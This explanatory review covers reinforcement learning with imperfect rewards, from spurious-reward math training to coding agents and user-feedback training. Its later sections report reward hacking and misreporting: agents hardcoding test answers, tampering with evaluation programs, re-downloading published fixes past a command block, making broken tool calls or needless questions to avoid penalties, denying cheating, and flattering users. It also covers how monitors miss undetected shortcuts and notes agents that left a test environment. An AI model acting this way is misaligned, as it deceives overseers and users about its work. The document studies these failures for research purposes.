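A model's score can rise during training even if the rewards contain no information about the answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-weight mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on several kinds of reward. They measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The table shows the results from the first version of their abstract.

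| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, but they often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models did before this training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python-like code, without running it, in 65% of its answers, and training on uninformative rewards raised that to more than 90%. According to the plain-language summary of *Spurious Rewards*, these models do better when they reason in code, so strengthening the habit raised their scores without teaching them anything new. The training could not help models that had no similarly useful habit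 to strengthen.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes would cancel out on average. Suppose the clipping parameter ε is 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, and beyond that only downward pushes count. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but if it falls below 0.72, only upward pushes count. On balance, clipping favours whatever the model was already likely to write. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, so clipping would rarely have had an effect.

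*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checks, sets out two rival explanations. The first is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark it could not have memorised, and the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards make Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. This is compatible with the effect of clipping, since a memorised answer is also one the model was already likely to write.

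The second rival explanation is that a strong model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. Its supporters argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and point to gains in models outside the Qwen family. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different continuations.

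An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. It used two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its initial training and one from after a further 5 billion tokens. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the results differed. The difference must have come from the checkpoints themselves, most likely from their earlier training.

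The starting score also affects how impressive a gain looks. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues describe an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised ones. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

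*Checking the Checkers* considers the cause unsettled because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Shao and colleagues recommend testing training methods on several families of models and using random rewards as a control. A gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the model has learned from its reward.

### Right answers and wrong answers

Informative rewards make right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied these effects separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight answers to each. In one version, the models learned only from right answers, with a reward of +1. In another, they learned only from wrong answers, with a penalty of −1.

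They measured the results with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If n attempts at a problem include c correct ones, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the earlier group, with two correct answers out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k shows whether the model can find a solution at all.

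Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on right answers raised pass@1, but with more than about eight attempts per problem, the model did worse than before training. Training only on wrong answers, with no reward for right ones, improved pass@1 about as much as PPO and GRPO did. At 256 attempts, the model trained this way still did as well as the original or better, and it generally did better than models trained with the other methods.

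Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how an update moves probability between tokens. Suppose the model has three possible next steps, where A leads to a wrong answer and B and C lead to right ones. The table shows one update of the kind they describe, with an invented step size.

| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After the model tries A and gets a penalty | 41% | 36% | 23% |
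| After the model tries B and gets a reward | 44% | 37% | 19% |

The penalty moves probability from A to B and C, according to how likely each already was. The reward for B takes probability from A and also from C, even though C was a good alternative. Over many updates, rewards concentrate probability on the solutions the model happened to find first, while penalties preserve more variety.

The result was more striking for Qwen3-4B, which scores 94.5% on MATH in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length. Zhu and colleagues trained the model in its other mode, which skips this reasoning. Training on wrong answers alone raised that mode's score to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Training on right answers alone did not improve it, apparently because it reinforced the short answers the model was already giving.

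A penalty can help only if the model's other options are good. Both models in these experiments come from the Qwen family and were already strong in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine existing knowledge rather than add new behaviour. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns considerably more from near misses than from random errors, and proposes training a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions.

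### New abilities or more reliable ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues tested whether training with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities. They compared models of several families and sizes before and after training with various algorithms, and concluded that the original models could already produce every line of reasoning the trained ones used. The original models could also solve some problems that the trained ones no longer could.

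Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%, because before training, 256 attempts at the second problem had a 92% chance of including at least one success.

This result is plausible because GRPO depends on successful attempts. If no answer in a group is correct, the model learns nothing from that group, so training starts from solutions the model can already find by chance. But a model that becomes more reliable at single steps may start to solve problems that need many steps, and those solutions then earn rewards too.

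DeepSeek's experiments with a smaller model also suggest that the starting model matters. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate R1's solutions. DeepSeek concluded that the reasoning patterns of larger models are crucial.

Reinforcement learning also changes the model's weights in a simple way. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) split the total change in each set of weights into separate directions and kept only the strongest one, scaled up to the size of the whole change. This recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning on average. Imitation and other training on example solutions changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much and did not show this pattern. Such a small, concentrated change fits the idea that reinforcement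 learning mostly redirects abilities the model already has, though a small change in weights could in principle produce new behaviour.

However, pass@k is an imperfect test of ability because it counts lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct answer 23% of the time. Pass@k is also a poor measure of usefulness. A person who asks a question once gains a lot if the chance of a correct answer rises from 1% to 60%, whether or not the ability is new.

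Later work has also shown that the loss at high k is avoidable. Zhu and colleagues saw it with PPO and GRPO but not with penalties alone, and giving penalties more weight improved results overall. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives it a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. This is good evidence that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. But the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show how much a model can discover from the reward alone.

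## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero's programs for passing a set of tests, and tests are also the usual reward for coding agents, which read and edit real software over many steps. Suppose an agent has to write a function that counts the vowels in a word, not including y. It earns a reward of 1 if the function returns 2 for "robot", 1 for "park" and 3 for "delivery". This program earns the reward:

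```
def count_vowels(word):
    return {"robot": 2, "park": 1, "delivery": 3}[word]
```

The program looks the word up in a list of the three expected answers and crashes on any other word. A program that counts vowels correctly earns the same reward, and so does one that leaves out the letter u, because none of the three words contains a u.

Users want the function to work for every word, but the tests cover only some words, so passing them is a proxy for working code. A fourth test that the agent hasn't seen, such as "gate", would expose the lookup table but not the missing u. Rare bugs take many tests to find. If a bug affects one word in 100, testing 100 random words will reveal it 63% of the time, and testing 300 will reveal it 95% of the time.

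Tests can also be wrong. If the author of the third test counted the y and expected 4, a program that followed the instructions would fail and a lookup table containing the wrong answer would pass, so training would reward only cheating.

### Qwen3-Coder-Next and the published fix

Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in early 2026, took a different shortcut by looking up a solution that a person had already written. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened.

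Many of the training tasks came from GitHub, a website where programmers share projects and propose changes to them. The team took changes that had fixed a bug, separated each fix from its tests, and restored the project to its state before the fix. The agent received the old code and a description of the problem, and its reward depended mainly on whether its repair passed the tests. The team kept a task only if the tests distinguished the buggy version from the fixed one, and built about 800,000 tasks this way.

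Since these were real projects, the correct fix was usually still online, and it could also be in the history of changes that Git keeps for each project. The team knew this and removed the links to the online project, along with the branches and tags that could lead to later versions. But in the later stages of training, the agent began to reconnect its copy to GitHub or download the project again, and it found the fix there. A copied fix passes the tests, so the agent earned the full reward.

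Cutting off the internet would have solved this, but the agent also needed it to install software and read documentation. The team instead blocked any command that contained both a link to the project's online repository and a term for network access, such as "git" or "curl". The agent got a message saying the action was prohibited.

Cao and colleagues plotted the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real open-source projects, during training with and without the block. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve the answers with Git commands as it became more capable, so the score no longer measured its ability to repair code. With the block, the agent's average number of turns per task grew from 50 to 130, which the researchers interpret as a new ability to work on long problems. They inspected records of the agent's work by hand and report that the block effectively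 eliminated the cheating.

The Qwen team later measured honest and dishonest successes separately in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team trained another model, Qwen-Turbo, with and without a monitor that examined the agent's commands, network access and edits. The monitor reduced the reward when these matched a known shortcut, such as searching for the original fix. Between rounds of training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list.

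Without the monitor, the share of tasks passed could keep rising while more and more of the passes relied on shortcuts. When the researchers counted those passes as failures, the score fell sharply late in training. The monitored run had no such drop. The table shows the final results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Passed without a known shortcut | Passed with one | All passes |
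|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | No | 36.5% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| | Yes | 65.0% | 0.7% | 65.7% |
| Multilingual | No | 50.7% | 23.8% | 74.5% |
| | Yes | 66.3% | 0.8% | 67.2% |
| Pro | No | 33.4% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| | Yes | 50.3% | 0.1% | 50.4% |

The monitored model passed fewer tests on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the wrong model.

In this experiment, the same monitor set the penalties and counted the shortcuts, so if the model had learned a trick that the monitor couldn't recognise, the table would show it as an honest pass. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had warned in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that such penalties discourage the cheating a monitor catches but also favour the cheating it misses. METR suggested using monitors to find the flaws in a task and then repairing the task instead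 of punishing the model.

### Better tasks and better tests

Several teams now try to remove the shortcuts before training. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that its agent fetched reference solutions from GitHub and through pip, the standard installer for Python packages. A pip command doesn't have to contain a link to a repository, so it could get past a block like Qwen's. The team disabled Git, hid the project's history and allowed network connections only to approved services.

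The agent's own machine can also contain leftover solutions. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that one model copied a finished version of the code from a folder created when the project was built. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used an agent to search its training tasks for such leaks. The agent found many that the researchers had not seen during training, so they repaired the tasks and ran the agent again.

Blocking a model from looking up solutions during training may keep it from becoming good at doing so. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a model trained with such a block scored slightly lower when the researchers lifted it afterwards. They think the model still tried to look up answers but had never learned to do it well. That makes sense, because failed attempts earn no reward.

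A protected task can still have incorrect tests. The Qwen team found tasks whose instructions were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions, and tests that required the output to reproduce the original programmer's typos. The team had a model check whether each task's instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Training on the tasks that passed this check improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. Faulty tests were especially common among tasks the model never solved, so some tasks that seemed hard were actually broken.

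Hidden tests make it harder to write code for specific answers, and running them on a separate machine keeps the agent from editing them. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, a separate container (an isolated computing environment) tests a copy of the agent's work after each step. Most of these checks also test what the agent built earlier, so it generally can't break old features to add new ones. When the task is to make code faster, the reward is

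r = c × v,

where c is 1 if the outputs are correct and v is 1 if the speed-up exceeds a threshold. Otherwise each is 0, so a fast program with wrong outputs earns nothing.

Hidden tests can still leak. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

After removing the leaks it knew about, the Qwen team also examined which behaviours correlated with passing. Qwen-Turbo passed 60.0% of its attempts overall.

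| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up an outside fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The researchers conclude that the clean-up reduced the advantage of most shortcuts, but not of retrieving a solution. But the low pass rates are weak evidence for this. An agent may tamper with the tests because it failed to fix the code properly, and tampering could then raise its chance of passing, even if that chance stays below average.

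Ordinary tests are less useful for a web page, which can run without errors and still look bad. The Qwen team first used a model to judge the code and screenshots, but the agents learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. The team then had a program operate the page in a browser and based the score on how the page behaved. With this scoring, code length stayed stable.

To grade whole programs written from a description, the team used an agent as the evaluator. Early versions sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best program from a small group in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%, but even more detailed instructions lowered this to 59.6%. The team concludes that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve.

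### How often models cheat

Estimates of how often models cheat depend heavily on the tasks and the detection method. In its 2025 study, METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its attempts at HCAST, a large collection of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every attempt. The RE-Bench tasks were harder, and the model could see the whole scoring program, which may have made the program easier to exploit.

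METR asked o3 to make some code run faster. The model wrote code that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated. The code also prevented the scoring program from measuring the real running time. The boat in CoastRunners had no information about what its designers wanted, but o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether its plan matched the user's intention. On some other tasks, it consistently defended what it had done.

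METR found cases by inspecting unusually high scores and by having people review attempts that another model had flagged as suspicious. When it used both methods on the same attempts by an earlier Claude model, it found five cases, only two of which both methods caught. The true rates may therefore be considerably higher than the measured ones.

METR also added different instructions to one of the tasks on which o3 often cheated, and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

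| Added instruction | Attempts with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 attempts per version, differences of 10 or 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that a simple request was far from enough on this task, but it can't rule out a modest effect. Other experiments found one. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating during training in four models but did not prevent it. One of those models could still identify the tricks as reward hacking, yet described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

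Some researchers design tasks so that cheating is easy to recognise. In ImpossibleBench (2025), a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, the tests contradict the instructions, as in the vowel test that counts the y. An agent can pass only by cheating, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, independently built similar coding tasks with one wrong test. Their agents could decline to submit anything instead of cheating. Offering this option, or telling the model not to exploit the flaw, substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

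*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead puts detectable shortcuts into ordinary tasks, so that a program can record when an agent takes one. This avoids errors of judgement but measures only the planted shortcuts. Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark (2026) tests agents that can use tools. According to Rogero, the model's reasoning included an explicit justification in 72% of the benchmark's cheating episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

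In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to break the rules in cybersecurity tests, for example by searching for published solutions or attacking systems outside the task. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models did not admit to these attempts when asked.

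Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

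### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites an analysis by the coding-tool company Cursor, which found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found a similar pattern, with Claude models as the exception. SpecBench (2026), a benchmark by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues for agents on long coding tasks, found less cheating overall in more capable models.

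All three results could be correct. Suppose an agent cheats only after its honest attempt fails. Its cheating rate is then the chance that the honest attempt fails, times the chance that it finds a shortcut, times the chance that it uses it. A more capable model fails less often but finds more shortcuts. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the weaker model finds a shortcut in 20% of its failures and the stronger model in 80%. Both use half of the shortcuts they find.

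| Tasks | Weaker model fails | Weaker model cheats | Stronger model fails | Stronger model cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Hard | 60% | 6% | 20% | 8% |
| Impossible | 100% | 10% | 100% | 40% |

The stronger model cheats less than the weaker one on easy tasks but four times as much on impossible ones, although both are equally willing to cheat. The calculation is too simple for agents that look for a shortcut before trying the task, but it fits Thaman's finding that models that do not cheat on standard tasks may do so on harder versions.

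A model's tendency to cheat also depends on its training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Across eight kinds of task, cheating increased by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Some of the increase may come from greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to cheat. But the exceptions for GPT and Claude models also suggest that a company's training methods matter. The AI Security Institute likewise attributes cheating largely to training methods, not to capability alone.

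### Low rates in late 2026

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than most of their rivals in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The definition of cheating covers more than software tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

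Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The score is the average share of runs in which a model cheated. The table combines results from the tracker with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
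| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, and the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are also among the most capable public models, so high capability doesn't have to come with frequent cheating. The differences near the top are less certain, because a model that cheated one time in five in a single scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%.

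The low scores also can't be compared directly with the 12.6% that the AI Security Institute measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the tasks and definitions differ. They don't show how the models behave on harder tasks or when the models don't suspect a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into another company's systems, apparently looking for the answers to an evaluation.

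A model may also have learned to cheat without being detected. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It said that ruling this out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a conventional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

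## Cursor's Composer and ChatGPT: learning from users' reactions

A programmer who asks a coding agent for a change usually reacts to the result by keeping the new code, deleting it or complaining. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses these reactions as rewards for its agent Composer. In April 2025, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used to train an update. The updated chatbot flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

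Composer does most of its learning in simulated coding sessions. A simulated computer behaves much like a real one, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate. They therefore train Composer on real users after the simulated training.

### One cycle of real-time RL

Each cycle has six steps:

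1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users who let the editor choose a model for them.
2. The editor records how they respond, over billions of tokens of interaction.
3. Cursor's software turns the responses into rewards. The company keeps the formula secret.
4. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
5. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to make sure it has not become much worse at anything.
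6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

This takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

The speed matters because training a new version on reactions to an old one can make it worse. Suppose Composer writes about ten comments in a typical edit and users prefer four. Training on their reactions brings the number down to four. But those reactions all concern edits with eight to twelve comments, where users wanted fewer, so another round of training on them would bring the number down to one or two. Only reactions to the new version can show that users no longer want fewer comments. Data from the same model that is being trained is called on-policy, and Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes this kind of overshooting more likely.

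Live feedback is also noisy because each request gets only one attempt, so a complaint may mean that Composer did badly or that the task was hard. In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and an algorithm such as GRPO can compare the attempts. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano and his collaborator Dmytro Dzhulgakov, Dzhulgakov adds that a failed live attempt annoys a customer rather than just wasting some computing time. The model also has to be good before live training can begin, since people who dislike it will stop using it and provide no feedback.

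Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the original rates or the margins of error. If the first figure is a relative change and 80% of edits stayed before, 81.8% would stay now.

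It is unclear how much users' live reactions contribute to Cursor's newest models. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. The two had already released a jointly trained model in July, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes training the next version with reinforcement learning on many kinds of agent tasks, but does not mention users' reactions.

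### When a broken tool call beats an honest attempt

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Some of its calls are invalid, and Cursor at first discarded those cases from the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Simple numbers show why. Let success earn +1 and failure −1, and let p be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. The expected reward for trying is

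p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

A discarded case doesn't change the model, so it is equivalent to a reward of 0. A broken call therefore earns a higher expected reward than trying when 2p − 1 is below 0, which happens when the chance of success is less than one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A broken call then earns −1, so trying is better if there is any chance of success.

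| Chance of success | Trying | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, but the model could have learned it without reasoning about rewards. Each failed attempt at a hard task shifts some probability to broken calls, and training never makes those calls less likely because it excludes them.

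The threshold can differ from one half. Many algorithms first subtract the average reward, which makes a discarded case as good as an average one. If Composer succeeded at 80% of all tasks, the average reward would be 0.6, and it would do better to make a broken call than to try any task where its chance of success was below 80%. As Composer learned to avoid the hardest tasks, the average reward for the rest would rise, and so would the threshold.

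An option worth 0 can also be useful. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit as they type, and it should stay silent when it can't tell what they will do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate this with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

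0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to make a suggestion only if the chance is above 25%. The real reward was more complicated, but the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

### Questions in place of edits

Composer's second trick, which it learned in training, was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose that part if it made none. The habit was harder to fix than the first trick because users sometimes want such questions, as when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward function meant that asking never became the worse choice, and the share of replies with edits dropped sharply.

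Counting every question as a failure would teach Composer to guess what an ambiguous request means. A moderate penalty would work better. With the rewards from the earlier example and a penalty of 0.4 per question, asking beats editing only when a good edit is less than 30% likely (2p − 1 < −0.4). A more precise rule would also give a question credit for any later edit that it improved. Jackson and colleagues report only that they modified the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

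They noticed the problem because they were monitoring how often Composer edited. The first measure in the A/B test, the share of edits that users keep, could have hidden it. If Composer makes 100 edits and users keep 80, the share is 80%. Suppose it then avoids the 20 riskiest edits, half of which users would have kept. Users now keep 70 of 80 edits, so the share rises to 87.5%, even though they get ten fewer useful edits.

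Cursor now has separate tests for such habits. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one for ambiguous requests and another for questions the model should answer without editing code. The company also watches for new habits during simulated training and occasionally adds rewards to correct them. At one point the model started writing long chains of reasoning in code comments.

### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

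The update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, reached all users on April 25, 2025. OpenAI later acknowledged that the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

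OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

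An invented example shows how a shift in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.78. If they have a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.04. The two answers tie at a weight of 0.4, so several small changes that each seem harmless can together push the weight past that point. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the ratings probably contributed, but this hasn't been proven.

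Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI trusted the test results over these impressions and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

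The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people rate flattery highly, a model trained on ratings will learn to flatter and then do well in a test that also uses ratings.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to the opinions of hands-on testers, and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results look good.

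### Which faults users notice and which they reward

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores reactions. But they argue that real users also make reward hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, which alerts Cursor to the flaw the model exploited.

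This is partly right. A lookup table that passes three tests is no use to someone who needs to count the vowels in other words. Keeping an edit is also a more meaningful signal than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, since a programmer who keeps bad code has to keep working with it. Cassano says models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks to earn more reward there, which is a reason to prefer the real one.

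But Composer's two tricks are poor examples of the argument. Broken calls and needless questions may well have annoyed users, but the annoyance did not lower the reward, because Cursor discarded the broken calls and had no edits to score after a question. Cursor discovered the needless questions through monitoring rather than widespread complaints. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but it would also be true of a simulated reward that did the same.

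Users can correct a fault only if they notice it in time, dislike it, and react in a way that the reward counts. Many faults fail one of these conditions:

| Behaviour | Likely reaction | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | The user complains | Falls |
| Code with a rare bug or a security hole | The user keeps it, unaware of the fault | Rises |
| A needless question | The user is annoyed, but there is no edit to score | None |
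| Flattery | The user enjoys it | Rises |
| A justified refusal | The user resents it | Falls |

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a rare bug can take far longer to appear. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that people can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so they trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its scores with those of reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. With weights of 0.1 for predicted hearts, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the chatbot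 received 9.7% more hearts than a version trained without this signal. When the weight for predicted hearts was 0.3, it received 28% more.

The scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Too much weight on hearts could also lead the model to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often give a heart when they end a conversation warmly. The reward model also tended to give valid refusals low scores, and filtering its training data barely helped.

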